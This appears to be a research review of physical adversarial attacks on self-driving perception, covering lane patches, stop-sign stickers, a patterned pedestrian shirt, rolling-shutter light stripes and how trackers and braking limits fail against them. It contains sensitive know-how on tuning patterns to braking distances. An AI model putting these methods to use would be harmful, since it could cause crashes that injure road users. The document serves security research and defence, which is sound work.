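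In a later test, the researchers printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and placed openpilot's camera in front of them. With the patch, the system requested a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had calculated, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without it. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every attack run. The researchers also drove a 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot at 28 mph past cardboard boxes placed just outside its lane. They fed false lane lines from the simulation into the software before it applied its steering limits, so the limits remained active. The car hit the boxes in all ten attack runs and in none of the ten runs without the attack.

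No test on a real road covered the whole sequence, from a full-size printed patch to a real car leaving its lane. The researchers also had full knowledge of the network, and a patch designed for one version of openpilot worked on another in only 63% of cases on average. The results are therefore strong evidence that steering limits alone do not stop a persistent error, but weaker evidence about how often such an attack would succeed on an unfamiliar car.

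### Stickers at an intersection

A year earlier, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) had described two kinds of lane attack on a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. The researchers first tried to make the car overlook a real lane line, but succeeded only by placing patches around it that they thought a driver would notice. They concluded that the lane detection was robust and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and half-covered lines.

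The team found it easier to make the car see a line that wasn't there. They put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where no real lines guided the car. The car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right and steered across the intersection into the oncoming lane. The report doesn't give the number of runs, so we don't know how reliable the attack was. Steering limits offer little protection here, because drifting into the next lane over the length of an intersection takes no more sideways acceleration than an ordinary lane change, and the system is following what it has detected as a normal lane.

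In a statement that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its results, Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. This argument is stronger here than against the Dirty Road Patch, because a car that crosses an intersection gradually gives an attentive driver more time to react, but it relies on the driver as the only safeguard.

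The absence of real lane lines probably mattered. When Sato and colleagues drew false white lines on roads with proper markings, the lines succeeded in only 2.5% of cases with 12 metres of road and 54% with 36 metres, even in the best position they found. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also rates drawn lines as less effective than the patch, but treats the weakness as more serious because anyone can add a line to a road.

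More recent work describes further lane attacks but doesn't settle how current production cars would respond. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions false lanes projected by drones or shown on digital billboards, and manipulated training data that gives networks hidden flaws, which a traffic cone can trigger. Its own attack targets a newer kind of network, which builds a map of the surrounding road while the car drives. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examines cases with no attacker in which production lane-keeping systems fail to warn the driver. The earlier studies it reviews name faded markings, low contrast and rain as causes of poor lane detection. All of these can last for a long stretch of road, so they can get past the steering limits in the same way as a patch.

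### False braking and late braking

Regulation 171 sets no numerical limit on how hard a system may brake. It requires deceleration to remain manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic, unless harder braking is needed for safety. The limit therefore depends on perception, because a falsely detected obstacle gives the system a reason to brake as hard as it can. The regulation also requires the car to have automatic emergency braking, which the assistance system may not suppress.

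A brake command that lasted only one frame would do little harm, since 50 milliseconds of braking at 5 m/s² reduces the car's speed by 0.25 m/s. However, an emergency brake that released whenever the detector missed the obstacle for a frame would be of little use, so designers have reason to let braking continue once it has started. One wrong decision can then cause a second or two of hard braking.

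The danger is a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 35 mph, the second follows one second (15.6 m) behind the first, and its driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes at 5 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed, the gap shrinks to 5.6 m before the second driver responds, which is enough to avoid a collision. If the first car brakes for two seconds, only 0.6 m remains and the second car is still closing at 10 m/s (22 mph), so a crash is practically certain.

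Designers therefore require confirmation before hard braking, for instance detections in several consecutive frames or agreement between two sensors. The wait is expensive if the obstacle is real. At 35 mph and a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car needs 15.3 m to stop. If it first detects a pedestrian at exactly that distance and brakes at once, it stops just in time. If it waits for a time *t* before braking with deceleration *b*, it reaches the pedestrian at a speed of

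$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2\,b\,v\,t}$$

A delay of 0.1 seconds results in an impact at 11 mph, and a delay of 0.3 seconds in one at 19 mph. Impact speed grows with the square root of the delay, so the first few frames of waiting add the most speed. Light braking at 2 m/s² during a 0.3-second wait lowers the impact speed only from 19 to 17 mph. Uber's test car in Tempe had one second of such delay built in.

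A hiding attack can delay braking further just by interrupting the confirmation, as with the creation count. Sensors that fail independently ease the trade-off, because the system can confirm an obstacle within a frame or two if LiDAR or radar detects it in the same place.

The Camry tests show how a cautious setting can fail. The car's emergency braking did not activate in any of the ten collisions. Sato and colleagues suggest this may be because, according to the owner's manual, the system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 6 metres from the boxes. The lane departure warning never sounded, because it relied on the same false lane lines as the steering.

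Cardboard reflects radar poorly, and the boxes were not in the car's path until it swerved, so the braking system had little time to detect them. It might have done better against a truck. But Sato and colleagues also cite tests in which emergency braking in popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes, even without an attack. A braking system tuned to avoid false alarms offers limited protection when a steering error can take the car to the lane line in about a second.

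## Perturbations that hold across distance and angle

To get past filters, frame counts, votes and steering limits, an attacker needs a pattern that keeps fooling the detector throughout the car's approach. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether such patterns could exist.

### The 2017 dispute

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that physical adversarial examples posed little danger to self-driving cars. They photographed stop signs and altered the pictures with three standard attack methods, each of which adjusts the pixels of a single image until the network fails on it. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They considered this equivalent to viewing a real sign from a few metres away, because the prints were so small.

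The most effective pattern at close range came from a method that changes the image in many small steps. From 0.5 metres, the YOLO detector found 29% of these prints, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the altered prints and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the pattern made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the pattern's fine detail, which a camera cannot resolve from farther away. One coarser pattern, which they designed on a different network, worked better from 1.5 metres than from 0.5.

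The team also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, running YOLO on two frames a second. YOLO once mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but labelled it correctly in all the others, and the researchers attributed this to the detector's ordinary errors. They argued that any one pattern fools the detector only within a small range of distances, so a rolling majority vote over the frames would be enough to recognise the sign.

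The results from 1.5 metres are weak evidence, because YOLO also missed most of the unaltered prints. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that much of their optimisation acted on parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. The main limitation is that they tested only patterns optimised for a single view. They asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that works under most viewing conditions, and other researchers soon tried.

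### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation. At each step, this method simulates the altered object under randomly chosen distances, rotations, lighting conditions and camera noise. It then adjusts the pattern to work better on average over these views:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

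Here *x* is the original object's appearance, *x′* the altered one, and *t* a transformation drawn at random from the distribution T. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the network assigns to the false label *y* in that view, and *d* measures how different the altered object looks. λ sets how strongly the method penalises visible changes, and 𝔼 is the average over all transformations.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a classifier, a network that labels an image without first having to find the object in it. They 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern intended to make the classifier label it a rifle, and took 100 photos from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photos, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. For a baseball intended to be labelled an espresso, the counts were 59 for espresso, 10 for baseball and 31 for something else.

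These results show that a single pattern can work from many angles, but the range of distances was narrow. In the simulated views, the farthest camera position was only 20% farther than the nearest. By comparison, a stop sign triples in size in the image as a car approaches from 45 to 15 metres. Athalye and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution of views, and that a wider distribution generally requires a more visible change to the object.

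Even within the distribution, an attack that works well on average can fail at some distances. The logarithm penalises a view in which the false label is very improbable, but the method can still leave a few such failures if they allow enough improvement elsewhere. Suppose an approach lasts three seconds, or 90 frames, and errors in different frames are independent. One pattern hides a sign in 86% of frames at every distance. A second hides it in 95% of frames over nine tenths of the approach but in only 5% over the remaining tenth, which also averages 86%. If three consecutive detections create a track (H = 3), the tracker creates one in about 19% of approaches with the first pattern but in more than 99% with the second, because the sign is usually detected in each of the nine consecutive frames where that pattern is weak. The FTE attack had a similar gap in the tests by Wang and colleagues,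 where it almost never hid the stop sign between 15 and 20 metres.

### From classifiers to detectors

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to real stop signs. Their method, RP₂, which Wang and colleagues later tried on commercial cars, averages over photographs of signs from different distances and angles as well as simulated changes, because simulation alone can miss physical effects. It also limits the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, so it can resemble graffiti. With black and white stickers on a stop sign, a classifier gave the intended false label in 84.8% of the frames recorded from a moving car.

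In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from that work. In the lower-resolution videos, both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The team gave no percentages, but considered the effect so clear that a significance test would be pointless.

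Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to how the classifier had received its images. Eykholt's team had cropped each frame to the sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels. If the crop was close, this removed most of the changes in size and slant that a real approach produces. A detector has to locate the sign on its own, and its bounding boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position each time. The objection was justified for these signs, which had been designed for a classifier. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

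Two teams did so within a year. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes many boxes that may contain an object and then labels each one. The team therefore optimised the pattern over all the proposed boxes around the sign as well as over the simulated views. They printed one stop sign meant to be detected as a person, one meant to be detected as a sports ball, and one meant only to avoid being recognised as a stop sign.

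Indoors, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The "person" and "sports ball" signs avoided recognition in 14 of them, and the third sign in 11. Faster R-CNN labelled the third sign a clock with 99% confidence from 3 to 6 metres, but recognised it as a stop sign with 91% confidence from 7.6 metres.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) also moved from classifiers to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their original patterns had failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so they added random positions and rotations to the optimisation. YOLO v2 missed the sign in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors when a poster covered all of it, and in 85.0% and 63.5% when it had two rectangular stickers. They had not designed the patterns for Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign outdoors in 40.2% of frames with the poster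 and 18.9% with the stickers.

The outdoor figures are hard to apply to driving. Recording started only 9 metres from the sign, where a car at 30 mph should already be braking. The researchers also did not report how often the detectors missed an ordinary stop sign in the same conditions.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the range to 25 metres and the angle to 60 degrees on either side. They report success rates of up to 92.4%. Outdoors, the rates were over 60% against YOLOv3, over 78% against Faster R-CNN, and at most 72% against detectors they had not designed the patterns for.

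Their hiding attack, called SIB in the later car tests, disturbs both a detector's final output and the features computed in its inner layers. They also simulated the sign against realistic backgrounds, because detectors rely partly on an object's surroundings. For appearing attacks, they combined a long-range pattern and a short-range pattern in a single image. Neither pattern has to work at every scale, which addresses the problem Lu's team had identified.

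### Success rates and unbroken runs

Whether a track would survive depends on the longest unbroken run of misses, and for some of these tests the published frame counts limit how long that run could be. In the outdoor video of the poster, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 156 frames and found it in 59. Those 59 detections split the misses into at most 60 runs, so the longest was between 3 and 156 frames.

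| Test | Frames without a stop-sign detection | Longest run of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, poster, YOLO v2 | 156 of 215 | 3 to 156 frames |
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers, YOLO v2 | 146 of 230 | 2 to 146 frames |
| Eykholt and colleagues, poster, Faster R-CNN | 84 of 209 | 1 to 84 frames |
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers, Faster R-CNN | 47 of 249 | 1 to 47 frames |
| Chen and colleagues, "person" sign | 404 of 405 | 202 to 404 frames |
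| Chen and colleagues, "sports ball" sign | 445 of 445 | 445 frames |
| Chen and colleagues, any wrong result | 367 of 367 | 367 frames |

With a success rate of 72.5%, the track could therefore survive easily, or the tracker could delete it even at D = 60. Eykholt and colleagues noted that a real system would generally rely on the majority of frames, and that their attacks had fooled YOLO v2 in most of them. Such attacks would defeat a majority vote, but they might not defeat a rule that deletes a track only after consecutive misses.

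Chen and colleagues provide much stronger evidence of persistence. They drove towards each sign from about 60 metres away, with an ordinary stop sign beside it for comparison, and recorded 24 frames a second. Faster R-CNN found the ordinary sign in every frame. The shortest of the three possible runs lasts 202 frames, or 8.4 seconds, which is more than four times as long as the research rule requires to delete a track.

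The false labels were much less consistent than the misses. Faster R-CNN labelled the "person" sign a person in 190 frames and detected nothing there in 214. An attacker needs a stable false label to make the car track a false pedestrian, but not to hide a stop sign.

These results come from one video for each sign, recorded in a parking lot at 5 to 15 mph. The patterns also depended heavily on the detector. When Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photos of the third sign through seven other detectors, six recognised a stop sign in every photo. The low success rate on commercial cars, described earlier, is consistent with this dependence.

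These detectors all date from 2018 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current car would perform. The method has also worked on somewhat newer detectors when researchers optimised for the right distances, as Wang and colleagues did with their redesigned stop signs for YOLOv5.

### Light that follows the camera

An attacker who uses light can adjust the pattern as the car approaches, while a printed pattern stays the same. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes GhostStripe, a system of this kind built to produce stable results over consecutive frames.

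Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image line by line. If a lamp beside a sign changes colour very quickly, different lines record different colours, and the image shows coloured stripes across the sign, while a person sees only steady light. Unless the lamp matches the camera's frame rate, the stripes drift through the image and the sign's predicted label keeps changing. The sign also moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. GhostStripe therefore adjusts the light to the camera's frame rate and the car's position.

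The researchers drove a car with a camera from Apollo's reference design past a stop sign at about 10 km/h. The detector still located the sign accurately, with an overlap of about 0.94, but a separate classifier assigned the wrong labels. A Kalman filter would therefore receive normal positions, which would give no cause for rejection. Guo and colleagues measured how much the labels varied within 1.5 seconds, the period over which Apollo evaluates traffic lights.

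| Version | Wrong label (mean share of frames) | Most common or intended false label |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe, false label left to chance | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe, attacker chooses the false label | Not below 89.5% in any run | 83.2% |

On these averages, taking the most common label across frames would defeat the earlier method, because the correct label appears in 45.5% of frames and no single false label appears in more than about 22%. With either version of GhostStripe, the most common label would be false. When the label was left to chance, the median share of wrong frames was 96.8%, well above the mean, so most attack runs succeeded almost completely while a few largely failed. The failed runs protect the car on those approaches, but they provide little help on an approach where the attack succeeds.

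An attacker needs far more for GhostStripe than for a poster. They must install a lamp at the sign and a device that tracks the car, know the camera's specifications, and have either a copy of the sign classifier or a way to test images on it. To choose the false label, they must also attach a sensor to the camera's power cable inside the car. The system can target only one car at a time, and a second camera with different specifications would usually not show the same stripes. Guo and colleagues did not connect the classifier to a driving system, so their results are limited to the component level.

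### What still interrupts an attack

Distance is a common reason these attacks fail. Eykholt and colleagues observed that a distant camera records a sign's shape, colour and lettering but not the details of the attack pattern. GhostStripe also worked less well at a distance, producing the intended false label in only 46.7% of frames when the camera first had the whole sign in view, compared with over 80% within 25 metres.

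This happens because the camera exposes each line for one millisecond, during which it starts about 33 more lines, so stripes narrower than about 33 lines blur together. A sign 75 cm tall covers about 300 lines at 10 metres but only 94 at 32 metres, where it has room for fewer than three distinct stripes.

An attack that fails at long range then has to delete an existing track. A hiding pattern that works perfectly, but only within 25 metres, would cause 48 missed frames at 35 mph and 30 frames a second. That is enough to delete a track with the counts listed for Apollo and Autoware.AI, but not with D = 60.

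Steep viewing angles also defeat some patterns, but often too late to matter. All three of Chen's signs failed when the camera viewed them from 60 degrees to the side at close range, because the team had not simulated such views. If a sign stands 4 metres to the side of the camera's path, the viewing angle is only 15 degrees at a distance of 15 metres and reaches 60 degrees at 2.3 metres, when the car has almost passed the sign. Steep angles offer more protection on curves and at intersections, or when the pattern is on another vehicle that turns.

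Speed alone has not been shown to stop perturbations from persisting. Guo and colleagues found no clear difference between 10, 20 and 30 km/h, although they expect delays in their equipment to matter at much higher speeds. A faster approach may help a printed hiding pattern, as in the earlier calculation for sign memory.

Motion blur depends on exposure time as well as speed. At 35 mph, with the sign 15 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, an exposure of 1/500 second blurs the sign by about 1% of its width, which would hardly affect a coarse pattern. At 1/60 second, which a camera might use at night, the blur is about 9% and could erase finer details. Neither Guo's nor Chen's team measured the effect of blur separately.

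Lighting affects printed patterns and projected light differently. The poster's success rate fell by 13 percentage points against YOLO v2 and by more than half against Faster R-CNN from the laboratory to the outdoors. The two settings differed in more than lighting, so lighting may not account for the whole drop.

Guo and colleagues tested GhostStripe in a scale model, varying the light and the exposure. Strong ambient light weakened the attack, and they suggest that an attacker would have to avoid direct sunlight on the sign. In dim conditions, a camera may need a longer exposure, which blurs the stripes. At an exposure of 1/250 second, GhostStripe did not produce the intended false label at any distance.

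## What closed-loop tests show

Closed-loop tests provide evidence both for and against temporal smoothing as protection against perception errors. Complete driving systems recovered from thousands of random faults, but printed patterns designed for the right distances made a simulated car run stop signs in most trials. These errors differ mainly in when they occur and how long they last.

### Random faults and chosen faults

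Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, injected faults into two complete driving systems. NVIDIA's DriveAV drove a simulated car on freeways, and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 drove one in a city. Their tool, DriveFI, can imitate a hardware error by flipping one or two bits in the result of a calculation on the graphics processor. It can also overwrite a value that one module passes to another, for instance by deleting an obstacle, changing an obstacle's distance or class, or setting the throttle to maximum.

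The researchers measured danger by comparing two distances:

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

Here d<sub>safe</sub> is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d<sub>stop</sub> is how far it travels before stopping if it brakes as hard as is comfortable. A hazard was any moment when δ was zero or negative, either forwards or sideways. Lane boundaries counted as obstacles, so a hazard could be a lane departure as well as an imminent crash.

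Several weeks of testing with 5,000 random faults produced no hazards. The software crashed or froze in 7.35% of cases, which the researchers expect a backup system to handle. Only 1.93% of the single-bit faults silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and the car recovered every time. Jha and colleagues give three reasons. The systems recalculate their commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a new value soon replaces a wrong one. Kalman filters and PID controllers smooth out the remaining errors. In most scenes, nothing is close enough to the car for a brief error to matter. Because no fault caused a hazard, these tests can't show how much each of the three contributes.

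DriveFI then used a Bayesian network to choose faults instead of drawing them at random. The network is a statistical model of how the variables in the driving system depend on one another, trained on runs with and without faults. For every moment of a recorded drive, it predicts the car's speed, heading and steering angle one step after a given fault, and DriveFI recalculates δ from these values. Simulating all 98,400 candidate faults would have taken 615 days. DriveFI selected 561 of them in less than four hours, and 460 of those caused a hazard in simulation. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

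In one example, the car is travelling on a highway at 33.5 m/s (75 mph) when another vehicle moves into its lane, which reduces δ from 20 metres to 2. At that moment a fault raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer stop in time. With 20 metres to spare, the same fault would probably have been harmless.

The contrast between 0 and 460 hazards overstates the effect of timing, because the two sets of faults differed. If the random tests had drawn 5,000 faults from the same 98,400 candidates, they should have included about 23 of the hazardous ones. The random faults were probably mostly milder, such as bit flips that never changed a command. Some of the chosen faults, like the one in the throttle, occur after the tracker and so bypass it. Still, the hazards were concentrated in less than 1% of scenes, which shows that the same software can be very tolerant of errors at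 one moment and have almost no margin at another.

### The critical distances at a stop sign

An attacker can work out in advance when a car approaching a stop sign has no margin, because the car has to start braking at a predictable distance. From speed *v*, with deceleration *b*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. If the system is already tracking the sign, the attack also has to hide it for *D* consecutive frames before that point. The table is based on a deceleration of 6 m/s² and 30 frames a second.

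| Speed | Distance needed to stop | A tracked sign must vanish from (D = 6) | A tracked sign must vanish from (D = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 13 m | 33 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 18 m | 42 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 24 m | 52 m |

At 35 mph, a car travels 31 metres in 60 frames, so a tracked sign has to disappear when the car is about 52 metres away and stay hidden until it is 20 metres away.

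Many detectors don't find a stop sign at 52 metres. In 2023 tests of printed stop signs, Wang and colleagues found that YOLOv5 detected an unaltered sign in none of the frames between 40 and 45 metres, 25% between 35 and 40, 52% between 30 and 35, and 89% between 25 and 30. With YOLOv5, a pattern only has to prevent H consecutive detections between about 40 and 20 metres, a distance the car covers in 1.3 seconds at 35 mph. The deletion count offers more protection with a longer-range detector such as Faster R-CNN, which detected the unaltered sign in every frame, even at 45 metres.

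The original patterns, which Wang and colleagues later redesigned, were less effective at the distances that matter for braking. Their overall component-level success rates were 71% against YOLOv2, 53% against YOLOv3 and 41% against YOLOv5. Between the braking point and the farthest distance at which the detector could find an ordinary sign, the rates were 33%, 34% and 27%.

### Patterns redesigned for those distances

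Wang and colleagues traced the problem to how earlier researchers had simulated the sign during optimisation. Those methods sampled the sign's size in the image uniformly, as if a camera recorded every size equally often. In reality, a sign of width *w* at distance *x* has an image size of *s* = *fw*/*x*, where *f* is the camera's focal length. If the car travels at constant speed *v* and records η frames a second, the number of frames per unit of size is

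$$N(s) = \frac{\eta f w}{v s^2}$$

The camera therefore records far more frames in which the sign is small. For example, as the car approaches from 45 to 15 metres, the sign is in the smaller half of its size range for 75% of the frames, until the car is 22.5 metres away. Uniform sampling gives that half only 50% of the weight.

The first change was to sample sign sizes in proportion to 1/s², where s is the size. The second was to leave out distances at which the car is already too close to stop, because hiding the sign there achieves nothing further and optimising for those views makes the pattern worse at other distances. In a simulation with YOLOv2, a pattern optimised for sign sizes from 30 to 416 pixels hid the sign in 99% of frames between 4 and 5 metres, but in only 1% between 15 and 20 metres. A pattern optimised for 30 to 100 pixels hid it in 7% of frames between 4 and 5 metres and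 81% between 15 and 20 metres.

They printed new signs with both changes, filmed them on a real road, and fed the measured detection rates into the same simulated car. Each table entry gives the share of ten runs in which the car ran the sign, first with the original pattern and then with the redesigned one.

| Detector and attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP₂ | 0% → 100% | Not counted | Not counted |
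| YOLOv3, FTE | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | Not counted |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

The average violation rate rose from 0% to 72%. It would have been 20% with only the new size distribution and 28% with only the narrower range. Either change alone still leaves some distances at which the detector finds the sign, and detecting it in a few frames at the right moment is enough to create a track.

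The redesigned patterns worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to brake earlier, when the sign still looks small and is easier to hide. At 35 mph the YOLOv5 pattern had to work only beyond 20 metres, but at 25 mph the car could wait to brake until it was 10 metres from the sign. The pattern hid the sign in 47% of frames between 15 and 20 metres but in only 4% between 10 and 15, so the tracker could still detect the sign in time. The 10% in the table required another adjustment, which discouraged abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

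### A pedestrian in a patterned shirt

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a published T-shirt pattern that hides the wearer from a detector. They filmed the scenes on a real road but added the patterns digitally. The table shows how often the simulated car hit the pedestrian.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% → 50% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 10% → 80% |
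| 35 mph | 100% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 60% → 90% |

The car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original shirt pattern, which wasn't designed for particular braking distances. The finding that published attacks don't affect the whole vehicle therefore applies to the stop signs in this study, not to hiding attacks in general. However, the comparison doesn't include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt. If a detector finds pedestrians only at short range, the car might hit some of them at 35 mph without any attack.

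The original shirt pattern hid the pedestrian from YOLOv5 in 53% of frames, averaged over all distances, and the redesigned pattern did so in 56%. But the average collision rate over the three speeds was 23% with the original pattern and 80% with the redesigned one. The redesigned pattern was less effective beyond 35 metres, but its success rate was 62% at 10 to 15 metres, compared with 17% for the original, and 75% at 15 to 20 metres, compared with 37%.

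### How much the stop-sign study proves

With only ten runs per setting, the violation rates for individual settings are uncertain. If the car never runs the sign in ten attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, and if it always does, the true rate could be as low as 74%. The overall difference is much more certain, with 43 violations in 60 runs for the redesigned patterns and none in 60 for the originals.

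Wang and colleagues included only speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, which rules out the three settings marked "not counted". At 35 mph YOLOv2 could hardly meet that condition, because it never detected an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, and the car had to start braking farther away than that. But their summary of the original attacks lists no violations for any detector at any of the three speeds, which is hard to reconcile with leaving these settings out. The zero-violation result is most convincing for YOLOv5, which detected unaltered signs early enough at all three speeds.

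It also depended on the brakes and the tracker. The researchers tested the YOLOv5 patterns at 35 mph with different frame counts and a gentler deceleration of 3.4 m/s². The two values marked "about" are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Frame counts | Original pattern, 3.4 m/s² | Original pattern, 6 m/s² | Redesigned pattern, 3.4 m/s² | Redesigned pattern, 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 4, D = 6 (Apollo) | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
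| H = 3, D = 5 (Autoware.AI) | 50% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| H = 4, D = 40 (research rule) | About 40% | 0% | About 100% | 100% |

With the gentler braking, the car needs 36 metres to stop instead of 20, and the original pattern hid the sign almost completely beyond 30 metres. With this pattern, which had looked harmless under harder braking, the car now committed violations in up to half of the runs. Again, the test didn't include an unaltered sign for comparison. YOLOv5 detected an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres, so the pattern may not have caused all of these violations. Raising D from 6 to 40 didn't protect the car, presumably because the tracker never created a track.

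Every run included a tracker, so the study can't show how much protection the tracker provided. YOLOv5 detected the sign with the original pattern in 88% of frames between 20 and 25 metres. At that rate, even a simple majority vote would have been enough to recognise the sign in time. The absence of violations is at least as much evidence that the original patterns were weak at these distances as that tracking works.

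The simulation also favoured the tracker. It used the sign's exact position for every detection it kept, so the tracker was never tested on a displaced box. It also dropped detections independently, although real misses often occur in consecutive frames. In the extreme case, a pattern would hide the sign throughout an approach or not at all. The original YOLOv5 pattern, which hid the sign in 12% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, could then make a car at 35 mph run the sign in up to 12% of approaches. With an effect of that size, ten runs would include no failures more than a quarter of the time.

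Other choices favoured the attacker. The researchers designed each pattern with full knowledge of the detector, and the simulated car used only camera detections. It also deleted tracks after a fixed number of missed frames, whereas some commercial cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it. The redesigned patterns show that frame counts don't stop an attack that works at the right distances, but they don't show how often such an attack would succeed against a car on sale today.

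### Attacks on a small robot

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports closed-loop tests on a Yahboom X3, a small research robot that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network chose a point on the road from each camera frame, and the controller steered towards it. The robot limited how quickly its motor commands could change, but its software, as described, did not combine the network's outputs across frames. The researchers ran each attack ten times, and each run included 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack.

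| Attack | Average steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – |
| Pixel changes calculated in one step | 0.27 | 21% |
| Pixel changes calculated in ten steps | 0.42 | 69% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.27 | None |
| Dropped frames | 0.08 | 75% |
| Delayed frames | 0.07 | 75% |

Steering deviation is in the units of the robot's steering command. Losing three quarters of the frames hardly affected the steering, while false information in the frames changed it considerably. At a quarter of its normal 30 frames a second, though, the robot moves at most about 27 centimetres between frames at this speed, whereas a car at 35 mph would move 2 metres at that frame rate.

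The ten-step attack altered only every third frame and still caused the largest deviation among the attacks in the table. A filter that averaged several frames might have reduced the deviation, but the experiment didn't include one. The attack also ran on the robot's own computer and slowed it down. Dropped or delayed frames alone had little effect, so most of the deviation probably came from the altered images.

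The researchers allowed large pixel changes, up to about 57 of 255 levels for each colour value, and made them in software after the camera had recorded the frame. Only the projector attack used the physical scene. They didn't measure whether the robot left its lane or hit anything, so the results show that altered images affect the steering but not how dangerous the resulting movement was.

### Missing and false vehicles at an intersection

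*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) measured collisions directly in a much larger simulation study, with 18,356 runs of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way cross the car's path at up to 34 mph, and the car adjusts its speed to arrive during a gap. In 9,661 runs, the researchers altered the information about these vehicles between perception and control. The other 8,695 runs had only the ordinary sensor noise present in all runs. The paper leaves the effect of temporal filtering to future work.

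| Error | Odds of a collision compared with ordinary runs |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.2 times |
| A region 40 to 60 degrees wide is invisible | 4.9 times |
| All positions are rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| A false vehicle appears | 2.2 times |
| Information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 times |
| All distances are wrong by the same random proportion | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

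The odds of a collision also depended on how often the error occurred. The researchers set its probability at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. At 1% and 5%, collisions were no more frequent than in ordinary runs, even without a filter designed to remove such errors. At 10% the odds were 2.4 times as high as in ordinary runs, and at 50% they were 8.5 times as high. Only about 1% of ordinary runs ended in a collision, so an 8.5-fold increase in the odds means a collision in roughly one run in ten.

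As in the DriveFI tests, the situation mattered as much as the error. The odds of a collision rose sixfold when the missing or false vehicle was the first to cross, but fell to a quarter of the normal level when it was the third. A lag of 0.29 seconds didn't measurably increase collisions, but a lag of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. This suggests that the car could have waited 0.2 seconds to confirm each vehicle (H = 6 at 30 frames a second) without crashing more often, at least in a scene where it had plenty of time to see the traffic coming.

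Nascimento and colleagues also compared intermittent errors with permanent ones. For intermittent errors, the software decided in every cycle of about 14.5 milliseconds whether the error was present. For permanent errors, it decided only once, at the start of the run. The odds of a collision were 2.3 times normal with intermittent errors and 3.9 times normal with permanent ones.

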